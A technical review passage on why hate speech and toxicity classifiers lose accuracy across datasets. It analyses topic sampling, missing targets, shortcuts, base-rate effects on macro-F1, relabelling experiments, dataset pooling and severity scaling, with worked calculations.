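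Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained a BERT classifier on the Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets from Founta's and Waseem and Hovy's datasets. They then repeated the test after removing comments on the eleven Wikipedia topics from the training data. These are the shares of tweets that each version classified correctly:

| Test tweets | Trained on all comments | Harmless comments on Wikipedia topics removed | All comments on Wikipedia topics removed |
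|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Founta, hateful | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Waseem and Hovy, racist | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexist | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Founta, normal | 96% | 97% | 97% |

The classifier trained on all comments had a macro-F1 of about 0.90 on the combined tweets, despite failing on racism and sexism. Founta's abusive tweets make up 72% of the harmful test tweets, so they dominate the score. They are also the closest match in definition to Wikipedia's "toxic" class, which covers rude or disrespectful comments likely to make someone leave a discussion. Founta's "abusive" class covers strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language.

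Removing the harmless Wikipedia-specific comments improved all five results. These comments make up 58% of the harmless class, so a classifier can learn that talk about editing is harmless and become more likely to flag any other text. Classifiers trained only on the Wikipedia topics did this, finding more of the harmful tweets but also flagging many more normal ones.

The removal also changed the size of the training set and the balance between its classes, so Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tested these separately. Tripling the size at a fixed balance made no difference. Using fewer harmless comments helped the classifier find harmful tweets but made it worse on normal ones. Only the removal improved results on both kinds of tweet, so the topics must have mattered.

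The gains were only 1 to 5 points, though, and the classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets. Deleting irrelevant comments does not add the missing examples of sexism.

A dataset's creators can remove every comment on the Wikipedia topics before paying for labels. Ten people labelled each Wikipedia comment, so leaving out 54% of them would have avoided about 860,000 judgements. The removal left the score on Wikipedia's own test comments at 0.89, but accuracy on racist tweets fell from 35% to 32%. Someone also still has to decide from a few keywords which topics are safe to drop.

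### Targets missing from the sample

A search can also leave out whole groups of victims. In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) compared general hate speech datasets with datasets about particular targets. The general datasets were Davidson's and Founta's, without the offensive and abusive classes. The target-specific datasets concerned either women or race and immigration, and came from HatEval, Waseem and Hovy, and the Evalita and IberEval misogyny competitions.

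General and specific training data were poor substitutes for each other. Five models trained on general data scored between 0.51 and 0.61 in macro-F1 on Waseem and Hovy's sexism test, compared with 0.86 or 0.87 when trained on that dataset. Models trained on all the specific datasets together scored between 0.60 and 0.63 on Founta's test, compared with 0.79 to 0.86 for models trained on Founta's data.

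Combining several datasets about women mostly improved results on each of them. For example, the score of Google's language model T5 rose from 0.85 to 0.93 on IberEval. Some of that gain may come from tweets the datasets share, because most of HatEval's tweets about women came from the two misogyny competitions.

The clearest failures came when a model was tested on a target missing from its training data. T5 scored 0.46 on Waseem and Hovy's racism test when trained only on data about women, and 0.36 on Evalita's misogyny test when trained only on data about race and immigration. A program that never flagged anything would score about as well as T5 did on both tests.

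Bourgeade and colleagues also ran the T5 classifiers on about 6,200 tweets from a separate dataset of implicit hate, which records the target of each tweet. These are the shares that the classifiers recognised as hateful:

| Target (number of tweets) | Davidson | Founta | All data about women | HatEval, immigrants | Waseem and Hovy, racism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims (801) | 36% | 82% | 1% | 70% | 40% |
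| Black people (1,391) | 78% | 79% | 3% | 52% | 2% |
| Immigrants and refugees (1,386) | 25% | 47% | 2% | 67% | 1% |
| LGBTQIA+ people (87) | 44% | 63% | 3% | 38% | 0% |
| Gender (58) | 31% | 41% | 33% | 26% | 5% |

All these tweets are hateful, so a classifier that flagged too much would score well. This probably doesn't fully explain Founta's results, since only 7% of its training tweets were hateful.

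The choice of texts can narrow what a classifier detects, even when the written criteria are broad. Waseem and Hovy's criteria cover attacks on any minority, but the classifier trained on their racist tweets found 40% of the attacks on Muslims and almost none of those on other groups. One account devoted to attacking Islam wrote nearly all of the racist tweets.

The same thing can happen with any group. Suppose a team adopts Founta's written definition, which covers disability, but its search finds no attacks on disabled people. Training penalises a classifier only for errors on labelled texts, so it won't penalise the classifier for missing such attacks. If the word "wheelchair" appears only in harmless posts, the classifier can even reduce its training errors by treating the word as a sign that a post is harmless. Attacks on disabled people still count as hateful under the written definition,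 but nothing in the operational definition, which includes the sample, trains the classifier to flag them.

A classifier can sometimes detect hate against a group missing from its training data. The classifier trained on HatEval's tweets about immigrants found half of the attacks on Black people, perhaps because the two kinds of hate share some language. If annotators would label the missing texts as hateful, the problem is only covariate shift, which more data can fix.

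Tonneau and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real use. For each of their 12 languages and countries, they compared the targets that research datasets cover with the targets of hate in the random tweets. The closer the match, the better the best available classifier did on those tweets (r = 0.76). The number of labelled training posts did not correlate significantly with performance (r = −0.47).

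With only 12 data points, other differences between the languages could explain the correlation. The mismatch also comes from definitions as well as sampling. Political hate made up as much as 66% of the hate in German tweets, but many written definitions don't treat political groups as protected.

### Learned shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of what makes a text harmful, like the word "football" in Waseem and Hovy's tweets. A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a trained classifier uses the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test this by editing texts:

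1. A language model suggests surface patterns and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with one label in two separate parts of the training data.
3. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second model checks the result.
4. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

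On CivilComments, a toxicity dataset built from the Civil Comments platform, they found ten patterns, six of which contain identity terms. Removing the patterns changed the output of both BERT and RoBERTa. These edits often removed several patterns at once, but nine of the ten also passed a stricter test on BERT that removed one pattern at a time. Not all ten are shortcuts, since one is derogatory language, which is a good reason to call a comment toxic.

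Ravuru and Srivastava divided the test comments into 16 groups by label and by the identity mentioned. BERT classified 92.6% of all the comments correctly, but only 59.0% of those in the worst group. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, did slightly worse there, at 55.7%. Retraining only BERT's final layer on data balanced across the patterns raised its accuracy in the worst group to 71.8% and lowered its average accuracy to 91.0%.

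Ranking single words by PMI would have missed the identity terms, because the top ten words for CivilComments are all insults. The check that revealed "football" in one dataset can therefore miss a problem in another.

Zhao and colleagues tried to keep classifiers from learning shortcuts during training. Their method, CADET, divides the numbers that represent a post into four parts, meant to capture the author's motive, the target, the style and the context. It predicts the label from the motive part alone. It also switches the style between explicit and implicit, and penalises the classifier if its prediction changes.

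Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers on explicit hate and tested them on implicit hate, and vice versa, in four datasets. After training on implicit hate, BERT found only 44% of the explicit hate in AbuseEval. After training on explicit hate, it found all the implicit hate, but with a precision of 0.14, which suggests that it flagged nearly everything. The researchers attribute both results to reliance on surface cues. That fits the first result better than the second, since a classifier that relied on slurs should miss implicit hate.

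CADET had the best average F1 in both directions, but the reason is unclear. In the published equations, switching the style leaves the motive part unchanged, so the penalty would always be zero. Yet removing the penalty reportedly lowered F1 by 24 points, so the code must differ from the equations. The paper also gives two scores for CADET on AbuseEval, 0.99 and 0.90.

In a smaller but more direct test of the idea, GPT-4 reworded 1,000 openly hateful tweets in indirect language, and human reviewers kept the 375 that best preserved the meaning. Among classifiers trained only on explicit hate, CADET scored 0.76 on the reworded tweets. HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on abusive Reddit posts, scored 0.56.

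In ordinary datasets, some insults occur almost only with certain groups, so a classifier may fail to recognise a familiar insult when it is aimed at a different group. More detailed labels don't necessarily solve this problem. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found that models trained on labels for individual phrases, instead of one label per post, still learned accidental correlations. The researchers therefore generated about 364,000 synthetic posts in which targets and expressions are uncorrelated.

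## How much of the drop each cause explains

A researcher can roughly separate the effects of definition, text and base rate on a cross-dataset score with one calculation and one small annotation project:

1. Recalculate the classifier's expected score at the new dataset's base rate, keeping its error rates the same as on its home dataset. The difference from the home score is the loss due to the base rate.
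2. Have annotators relabel a sample of the new texts under the home dataset's definition, and score the classifier again. Any improvement is the loss due to the definition.
3. Attribute what remains mostly to unfamiliar text.

### The base-rate calculation

The calculation needs two error rates. The true-positive rate t is another name for recall. The false-positive rate f is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. As *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out, neither rate depends on the base rate, but precision does. With a base rate of π, the F1 scores of the two classes are

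F1 (harmful) = 2πt / (π + πt + (1 − π)f)

F1 (harmless) = 2(1 − π)(1 − f) / ((1 − π) + (1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − t))

and macro-F1 is their average. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same idea under the name "calibrated F1", which is the F1 score a classifier would get at a base rate of the researcher's choice.

Macro-F1 therefore changes with the base rate too. These are the scores of a classifier that always finds 68% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones:

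| Base rate | F1, harmful | F1, harmless | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 28% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 88% | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes the same weakness in macro-averaged precision and suggests recalculating it as if all classes were equally common. Researchers can also equalise the share of hateful texts across datasets beforehand. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) does this by duplicating or dropping harmless texts until 30% of each dataset is hateful.

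Keeping the error rates fixed assumes that the new harmful texts are as easy to detect as the old ones, and the new harmless texts as easy to leave unflagged. It also leaves out the base rate's effect on the threshold. A classifier trained where harm is rare tends to flag cautiously, so it will flag too few texts where harm is common. The calculation does not count this as a base-rate loss, although moving the threshold might repair it. Macro-F1 can also hide the effect. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko cut the harmless training comments from ten per toxic comment to one, macro-F1 only moved from 0.899 to 0.896, because the extra hits and the extra false alarms cancelled out.

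### Relabelling the same texts

Suppose a classifier trained on dataset A is tested on dataset B. Write L_A(x) for its expected error on text x by A's labels and L_B(x) for its expected error by B's labels. Write E_A and E_B for averages over each dataset's texts. The increase in error is then

E_B[L_B] − E_A[L_A] = (E_B[L_B] − E_B[L_A]) + (E_B[L_A] − E_A[L_A])

The left bracket compares two sets of labels on the same texts, so it measures the effect of changing the definition. The right bracket keeps the definition fixed and measures the effect of changing the texts. Both contain E_B[L_A], the error on B's texts when scored against A's labels, which a researcher can measure directly only by relabelling B's texts under A's definition.

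Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use existing labels to estimate how much of the drop each cause explains. They train a second classifier to predict which dataset an example comes from, and treat the examples it cannot place confidently as common to both. They then compare the original model's error on these shared examples under A's labels with its error under B's. They attribute the difference to labeling, and the rest of the drop to differences in which examples each dataset contains.

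This only works if the datasets have enough in common, and for text the overlap can be tiny for trivial reasons. OLID replaces user names with "@USER" and the multilingual dataset MLMA replaces them with "@user", so capitalization alone would identify which dataset many tweets came from. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined where the texts do not overlap. Relabelling avoids the problem because annotators can apply A's guidelines to any text.

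Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average, for example if B's annotators are stricter about swearing and more lenient about racism. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore proposes tests for subgroups with a large drop in performance.

Few researchers have relabelled texts and then rescored classifiers. In *Harmful Language Datasets* (2023), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had crowd workers relabel texts from Davidson's dataset, TRAC and the Wikipedia comments under five definitions. They also trained BERT classifiers on the original labels of other texts from these datasets, and scored them against both the original and the new labels.

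If definitions caused much of the drop, a classifier should do better on another dataset's texts once annotators have relabelled them under the definition it was trained on. Instead, the classifier trained on Davidson's hate speech labels lost 16 to 21 points of accuracy on the other sets of texts when they were relabelled under Davidson's definition. But it also lost 18 points, from 0.82 to 0.64, on texts from its own dataset, because the new workers did not reproduce the old labels even though the written definition had not changed. After subtracting that 18-point fall, the changes on the other texts are between −3 and +2 points, which is no sign of a definition effect.

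The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments gained 11 points on its own dataset under the toxicity definition and lost 4 on each of the others. This also doesn't support the idea that definitions caused the drop, but the evidence is weak because the experiment used at most 250 texts per dataset and agreement between annotators was low. Any relabelling project needs a control in which the same annotators relabel a sample of the classifier's own dataset, which this experiment happened to include. The annotators should also see the same context as the original annotators did, since *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that a text's label can change with its context.

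In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three language models label 600 random Civil Comments posts under the hate speech definitions of Waseem and Hovy, Davidson, Founta, and a fourth team. As a control, they also paraphrased one definition without changing its rules. Swapping definitions changed 2.9% to 5.0% of the labels, depending on the model, and paraphrasing changed 1.4% to 2.2%. About half of the apparent effect of a new definition could therefore come from its new wording.

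A change of 3% is large relative to the share of posts marked as hateful, which never exceeded 3.3% for any model under any definition. If two definitions each mark 3% of posts and disagree on 3%, their label overlap is only 1 − 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5. The real overlap is harder to calculate because the models could also answer "indeterminate". For definitions of protest, the models changed 40% to 47% of their labels, but Mamaev and colleagues had deliberately included borderline cases in that test.

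The same caution applies to *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026). Berlin and Swanda had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety test for language models, under six definitions of each category. They compared the labels with one another and with human labels. Pairs of label sets differed on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000 for non-violent crime, but on only 3 to 20 for hate speech. Berlin and Swanda attribute this gap to the clear boundaries of hate speech. But HarmBench has no hate speech category, so there may have been little hate speech to disagree about.

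For a cross-dataset test, the sample to relabel should come from the test set and include enough harmful texts. A language model can do the labelling if it reproduces the home dataset's labels on that dataset's own texts.

### From OLID to MLMA

In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to divide a transfer loss into its causes. They trained a classifier on OLID, which is in English, and tested it on MLMA, which has tweets in English, French and Arabic. The classifier was mBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on many languages.

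Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID's test set and 0.431 on MLMA's English tweets. Both sets are in English, so Ren and colleagues called the difference of 0.364 the dataset effect. Macro-F1 was lower still for French (0.366) and Arabic (0.254), and they called these additional losses of 0.065 and 0.177 the language effect. They concluded that the dataset matters much more than the language. They attributed the dataset effect mainly to different annotation standards, because OLID emphasises open swearing and insults while MLMA includes a lot of indirect discrimination.

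The dataset effect, however, includes everything that differs between the two English datasets, and one large difference is the base rate. In OLID's test set 27.9% of tweets are offensive, compared with 88.2% of the English tweets from MLMA. Ren and colleagues did not calculate how much this alone would lower the score, but their figures are enough to do so:

1. OLID's test set has 240 offensive and 620 inoffensive tweets, according to Zampieri and colleagues. Ren and colleagues report a recall of 67.9%, so the classifier found 163 offensive tweets and missed 77.
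2. The number of false alarms follows from the macro-F1. With 62 false alarms, F1 is 326/465 = 0.701 for offensive tweets and 1,116/1,255 = 0.889 for the others, which average 0.795. With 61 or 63 false alarms, the average would be 0.796 or 0.794. The false-positive rate is therefore 62/620 = 10%.
3. Among 1,000 English MLMA tweets, 882 are offensive and 118 are not. At the same error rates, the classifier would find 599 offensive tweets, miss 283, and wrongly flag 12 of the others.
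4. F1 would then be 1,198/1,493 = 0.80 for offensive tweets and 212/507 = 0.42 for the others. Macro-F1 would be 0.61.

So the score would fall from 0.795 to 0.61 even if the classifier recognised both kinds of tweet as well as before. That loss of 0.18 is about half of the 0.364 drop. With only 240 offensive test tweets, the true recall could easily be 6 points higher or lower, but the loss from the change in base rate would still be between 0.16 and 0.20.

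The same calculation for the other languages changes the comparison between dataset and language:

| | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive share in MLMA | 88.2% | 79.6% | 72.7% |
| Expected macro-F1 at OLID's error rates | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Actual macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Macro-F1 for flagging every tweet | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Loss due to the base rate | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
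| Remaining loss | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Ren and colleagues subtracted the English loss from the French and Arabic losses, which gave differences of 0.065 and 0.177. The English loss includes a larger base-rate component, and removing that component from all three losses raises the differences to 0.14 for French and 0.29 for Arabic. The Arabic difference is then larger than the remaining English loss of 0.18.

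Language doesn't fully explain even these differences, because MLMA is practically a separate dataset for each of its three languages. For *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019), Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues collected the tweets by searching for slurs, demeaning phrases and topics that were controversial among speakers of each language. The English data has 1,089 tweets that attack people over a disability and 514 that attack them over their sexual orientation, while the Arabic data has one and zero, respectively.

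Macro-F1 alone narrows the range of both possible error rates on MLMA but doesn't determine them. If the classifier flagged at most 10% of the normal tweets, its recall must have been about 40% in English, 20% to 23% in French, and 4% to 6% in Arabic, where it would have flagged almost no tweets.

The next step in explaining the remaining English loss of 0.18 would be to relabel some MLMA tweets under OLID's guidelines, which nobody seems to have done. The written definitions do not clearly support the idea that different annotation standards caused the loss. OLID's definition includes targeted offence whether "veiled or direct", so it should cover much of MLMA's indirect discrimination. Of the English tweets labelled for directness, 89% are "indirect", meaning the target is not named or is hard to make out. A classifier trained on OLID could miss such tweets because OLID contains too few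 like them, even if OLID's annotators would have called them offensive.

Some of the loss may also come from noisy labels, which lower every classifier's score, rather than from transfer. Annotators agreed very little on the English part of MLMA, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.153. Ren and colleagues' best model on these tweets, trained on OLID and about half of MLMA, scored 0.538. Compared with that model, the OLID classifier lost only 0.11 in English. The corresponding losses are 0.27 in French and, compared with the best model for Arabic, 0.43. Comparing models on the same test set also makes language look more important than the original comparison did.

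### Where the causes overlap

A dataset's base rate depends partly on its definition. MLMA has so many offensive tweets because of the search terms, but perhaps also because its annotators labelled more tweets offensive than OLID's would have. Suppose annotators using OLID's guidelines marked only 60% of the English tweets as offensive. At that base rate the expected score is 0.77, so the way the tweets were collected would explain a loss of only 0.03. The rest of the 0.18 loss would come from the definition, as Ren and colleagues thought. Relabelling the tweets under OLID's definition would settle this, because it would give both the base rate under that definition and a new score.

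The label mapping also affects the base rate. MLMA's annotators could give a tweet several labels, and 1,359 of the 5,647 English tweets have the label "normal". Ren and colleagues counted a tweet as inoffensive only if "normal" was its only label, which leaves about 660. The other 700 or so also have at least one hostile label, such as "offensive" or "disrespectful". If those tweets counted as inoffensive, the base rate would be 76%, the expected score would be 0.71, and the base-rate loss would be 0.09 instead of 0.18. The actual score would change too, but the direction cannot be determined without the classifier's outputs.

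The shares also depend on which change is counted first, because F1, unlike the error rate, is not an average over texts. A recall of 41% on MLMA and an unchanged false-positive rate of 10% would give the actual score of 0.431. At OLID's base rate, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a macro-F1 of 0.67. Counting the worse error rates first would then attribute 0.13 of the loss to them and 0.24, or 65% of the total, to the base rate. A recall of 46% and a false-positive rate of 30% would also give 0.431, but the base rate's share, calculated in the same order, would be 39%. "About half" is therefore a reasonable summary, but no exact percentage is correct. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by publishing both error rates for every test set.

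Attributing the rest of the drop to unfamiliar text is the least secure step, because the remainder also includes the effects of label noise, a badly placed threshold, and any relabelling errors. Training a classifier on the new dataset shows how high a score that dataset's labels allow, and moving the threshold shows how much of the loss can be recovered without further training.

### What 500 examples repair and damage

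Ren and colleagues also tested how much a few examples from MLMA help. They trained either the OLID classifier or a fresh copy of mBERT on 50, 200 or 500 tweets in one language, and ran each combination three times. The OLID classifier generally did better than the fresh model when there were few examples, so its earlier training was useful for MLMA.

With 500 examples, macro-F1 rose from 0.431 to 0.510 in English, from 0.366 to 0.608 in French, and from 0.254 to 0.684 in Arabic. In English, the fresh model repeatedly gave every tweet the same label when trained on only 50 or 200 examples. A sample of 50 English tweets contains only about six normal ones, compared with about 14 in Arabic.

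The new training lowered the score on OLID from 0.795 to an average of 0.435 after English tweets, 0.530 after French and 0.655 after Arabic. The three English runs scored 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248. Flagging every tweet in OLID would score 0.22, so the worst run had probably learned to flag nearly everything, because nearly all of MLMA's English tweets should be flagged. Far fewer of OLID's should be. If so, some of the drop came from the change in base rate, and a higher threshold might have undone part of it. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to training without any OLID tweets.

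If the OLID classifier clearly outperformed the fresh model, they had planned to take that as evidence that annotation standards, rather than a lack of model capacity, caused the original loss. Ruling out a lack of capacity is reasonable, since the same model improved a lot in French and Arabic. But a classifier trained on new examples learns how often to flag, what the new texts look like, and how the new annotators label them, all at once, so it could improve quickly whichever of these it was missing.

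Three uses of the same 500 tweets would help tell the explanations apart. Using them only to move the threshold would show how much the classifier gains from flagging more or less often. Training on them with labels based on OLID's definition, and testing on other MLMA tweets relabelled the same way, would show how much it gains from familiarity with the texts. Training on them with MLMA's own labels would add the new definition. In English, there is little quick recovery to explain, because 0.510 is only 0.04 above the score for flagging every tweet.

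### Keeping the old data in training

To avoid the damage, Ren and colleagues tried three ways of training on both datasets, using half of MLMA's tweets and keeping the other half for testing. One simply merged everything, which made 81% of the training data English. Another sampled tweets so that the smaller languages came up more often, which reduced the English share to 43%. The third continued training the OLID classifier on MLMA but mixed in OLID tweets equal to 30% of the MLMA data, a technique called experience replay. These are the macro-F1 scores:

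| Training | OLID | MLMA English | MLMA French | MLMA Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID only | 0.795 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
| OLID, then 500 tweets in the test language | 0.435 / 0.530 / 0.655 | 0.510 | 0.608 | 0.684 |
| Both datasets merged | 0.763 | 0.512 | 0.563 | 0.650 |
| Merged, with languages balanced | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.630 | 0.680 |
| OLID, then MLMA with replay | 0.754 | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.679 |

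(The three OLID scores in the second row follow training on English, French and Arabic tweets.)

All three methods lowered macro-F1 on OLID by only 3 to 4 points. But with replay, recall on OLID's offensive tweets fell from 67.9% to 50.0%, so the classifier missed half of them. Macro-F1 fell by only 4 points because the classifier also raised fewer false alarms. For a moderation team that mainly wants to find offensive posts, the loss would be much more serious than the table suggests.

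Arabic gained most from every method and English least, the same order as the share of normal tweets in the three languages. Ren and colleagues conclude that class balance is the dominant factor in transfer across languages, which fits poorly with their earlier emphasis on annotation standards. The order is weak evidence for either explanation, because Arabic also started with the lowest score and so had the most room to improve. The final scores mostly rise from English to French to Arabic, but macro-F1 would produce that order even if class balance had no effect on what a classifier learns. A classifier with identical error rates in all three languages would have expected scores of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.72.

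All of these results come from one model, mBERT, and three languages. Ren and colleagues ran each joint training method only once, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little. They also describe their label mapping as an approximation.

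## Pooling datasets, relabelling them and grading severity

A single classifier trained on a mix of OLID and MLMA did reasonably well on both. Other researchers have pooled more datasets, relabelled old texts, replaced yes-or-no labels with scores, or generated new training texts.

### Pooling thirteen datasets

In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) merged 13 datasets, including Davidson's, Founta's, OLID, HatEval and HateXplain. They kept only English tweets, removed near-duplicates and reduced every label scheme to "hate" and "not hate". This left 83,230 tweets, a third of them hateful.

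They fine-tuned BERT and three related models on each dataset and on the whole pool. To separate the effect of variety from that of size, they also drew a sample from the pool that was as small as the best single training set. These are the average macro-F1 scores on the test tweets of 12 datasets:

| Model | Whole pool (58,213 tweets) | Small sample of the pool | Best single dataset | Size of the last two |
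|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 5,290 |
| TimeLMs | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1,146 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1,146 |
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 2,098 |

Classifiers trained on the small mixed samples beat those trained on single datasets every time, and Antypas and Camacho-Collados conclude that variety helps even when dataset size is fixed. But they also made the mixed samples half hateful, while the single datasets were between 12% and 33% hateful, so the class balance changed along with the variety.

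This matters most on one test set of tweets about East Asia and COVID-19, 97% of which are hateful. A classifier that flags every tweet there would score 0.49. Models trained on the mixed samples scored 0.49 to 0.54, while those trained on single datasets scored 0.10 to 0.20. Without this test set, the advantage of the mixed sample is about 8 points for BERTweet and 2 for BERT, and it disappears for the other two models.

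The pool also contained training tweets from all 12 datasets, so these averages are weak evidence of transfer to a new one. To test transfer, Antypas and Camacho-Collados had an expert label 171 tweets posted around two awareness days, one about women's rights and one about homophobia. Models trained on the whole pool scored 0.51 to 0.64 on these tweets, while those trained on the small balanced samples scored 0.61 to 0.78. Only 20 of the tweets are hateful, so the exact scores are unreliable, but all four models did better with the smaller sample. The balance of the training data may have mattered more than its size for new tweets.

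Pooling can fill gaps in coverage. In a second task, classifiers also had to name the target. Those trained on HateXplain alone recognised no attacks on disabled people, while those trained on the pool reached an F1 of about 0.74 on that class. But 1,387 of the pool's 1,438 tweets about disability came from MLMA, so the test mostly measured how well the classifiers recognised other tweets from MLMA.

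### A definition nobody wrote

Pooled datasets can give opposite labels to the same kind of text. One of the 13 datasets covers hate towards political opponents in the 2020 US election. For OLID, Antypas and Camacho-Collados counted an offensive tweet as hate only if it targeted a group. If a tweet called a presidential candidate a disgusting pig, the election dataset's annotators might label it hateful, but it would be "not hate" in OLID because it insults an individual.

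Suppose the pool has 20 such tweets labelled hateful and 60 labelled harmless, and the classifier cannot tell which dataset a tweet came from. Training with the usual loss function then looks for the probability q that minimises

−20 log q − 60 log(1 − q).

The minimum is at q = 20 / (20 + 60) = 0.25, so the classifier leaves the tweet unflagged. If the numbers were reversed, q would be 0.75 and the classifier would flag it. The outcome depends on which team happened to collect more tweets of this kind. On another dispute, such as whether insults to men count, the classifier may follow the other team's rule because that team collected more of the relevant tweets. The resulting mixture of rules may not match any written definition.

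This may be why pooling lowered BERT's score on the election dataset. BERT scored 0.74 after training on that dataset's roughly 2,100 tweets alone and 0.61 after training on the whole pool, which included them. The different base rates could also have contributed.

A classifier with a separate output for each dataset can avoid the averaging. Talat and colleagues did something similar in 2018 by training one model on three sets of annotations as separate tasks. Someone still has to choose which output to use on new texts.

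### Relabelling under one set of categories

A more expensive solution is to discard the old labels. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, did this for guard models, the classifiers that screen what users type into a language model and what it answers. Their dataset, GuardZoo, combines 32,460 conversations from nine sources:

1. They merged categories that overlapped or often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, until 15 remained.
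2. Three language models from different companies labelled every conversation as safe or unsafe and chose the categories. If all three agreed on everything, their answer became the label. This settled 20,133 conversations.
3. Human annotators decided the other 12,327, using the category definitions and standard examples.

The procedure removes most of the disagreement between sources, but it still relies on models to label the easy conversations and people to label the hard ones. All three models can also assign a label that the annotators would have rejected.

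Mo and colleagues trained guard models on seven sources and tested them on the other two. Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, had an F1 of 0.90 on unsafe conversations from the seven training sources and 0.66 on those from the other two. Qwen3Guard, a similar model from Alibaba, fell from 0.91 to 0.37.

Part of this is prior shift. Accuracy and F1 together determine how many unsafe conversations a model found and how many errors it made, which limits what the base rate can be. Combining the limits from all the models tested gives a base rate of about 60% for the seven sources and between 15% and 24% for the two new ones. At its original error rates, Llama Guard 3 would score between 0.60 and 0.77 at the lower base rate, so the change in base rate explains at least half of its drop and possibly all of it. It cannot explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because that model found no more than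 about 35% of the unsafe conversations from the new sources. The same procedure labelled all nine sources, so most of that failure probably comes from unfamiliar text.

Relabelling also depends on a definition that people can apply consistently. Korre and colleagues had crowd workers relabel older datasets using five definitions. The workers were most consistent on "toxic" and on a catch-all for anything hateful, offensive, toxic or abusive, but even for these, Krippendorff's alpha stayed below 0.5. A classifier trained on Davidson's hate speech labels matched 76% to 82% of the catch-all labels but only 58% to 64% of the new hate speech labels. A broad category can make both annotators and classifiers look more reliable, but it no longer separates hate from swearing.

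### Labels from class names

*Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (Jin, Wanner and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to relabel texts without annotators. The method starts from a class name such as "Muslim" and adds words that occur in similar contexts. It assigns each post to the class whose words it most resembles, then trains a classifier on the highest-confidence assignments. Given a second dataset's class names, the method can relabel the first dataset to match.

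They used this to separate the effects of definitions and texts. Their test posts, from a dataset called SBIC, had six target groups:

| Training posts | Class keywords derived from | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Waseem and Hovy | 69.8% | 0.58 |
| Waseem and Hovy | SBIC | 75.1% | 0.58 |
| SBIC | SBIC | 81.4% | 0.77 |

Keywords and texts each account for about half of the loss in accuracy, but the texts account for all of the loss in macro-F1. The results differ mainly because the classifier in the second row never predicted "Asian", a class with only 34 of the 1,306 test posts but a sixth of the weight in macro-F1. The word "Asian" appears four times in Waseem and Hovy's training tweets.

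Jin and colleagues treat the keywords as the class definition, but the keywords also come from the texts, so the definition isn't fully separate from the texts. The method also only sorts known hateful posts by target. It doesn't detect hate, a task in which disputes over definitions are harder.

### One scale for severity

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus avoids a yes-or-no label. As Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, explain, annotators answered ten questions about each comment, for example how insulting or dehumanising it was and whether it called for violence. A statistical model then combined the answers into one score. It belongs to a family named after the mathematician Georg Rasch, who developed such models for tests. In a school test, the chance of a right answer depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here, a comment's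 hatefulness takes the place of ability:

log(p_nijk / p_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that annotator j gives comment n the rating k on question i, as opposed to the next lower rating. It depends on four numbers, which the model estimates from all the ratings together:

- θ_n is the comment's hatefulness, the score that the corpus reports.
- δ_i is the difficulty of the question. It takes a more hateful comment to get a high rating for genocide than for insult.
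- α_j is how high the annotator's bar is.
- τ_k is how hard it is to reach rating k from the one below.

For a comment with θ = 1, an insult question with δ = −1, an average annotator with α = 0, and τ = 0, the log odds are 2, so the higher rating is about 7.4 times as likely as the lower one. For an annotator with α = 1, it is only 2.7 times as likely. The model can therefore give two comments with the same ratings different scores if one had stricter annotators. This requires the annotators' ratings to be linked, so each annotator rated 26 comments, including six from a small shared set.

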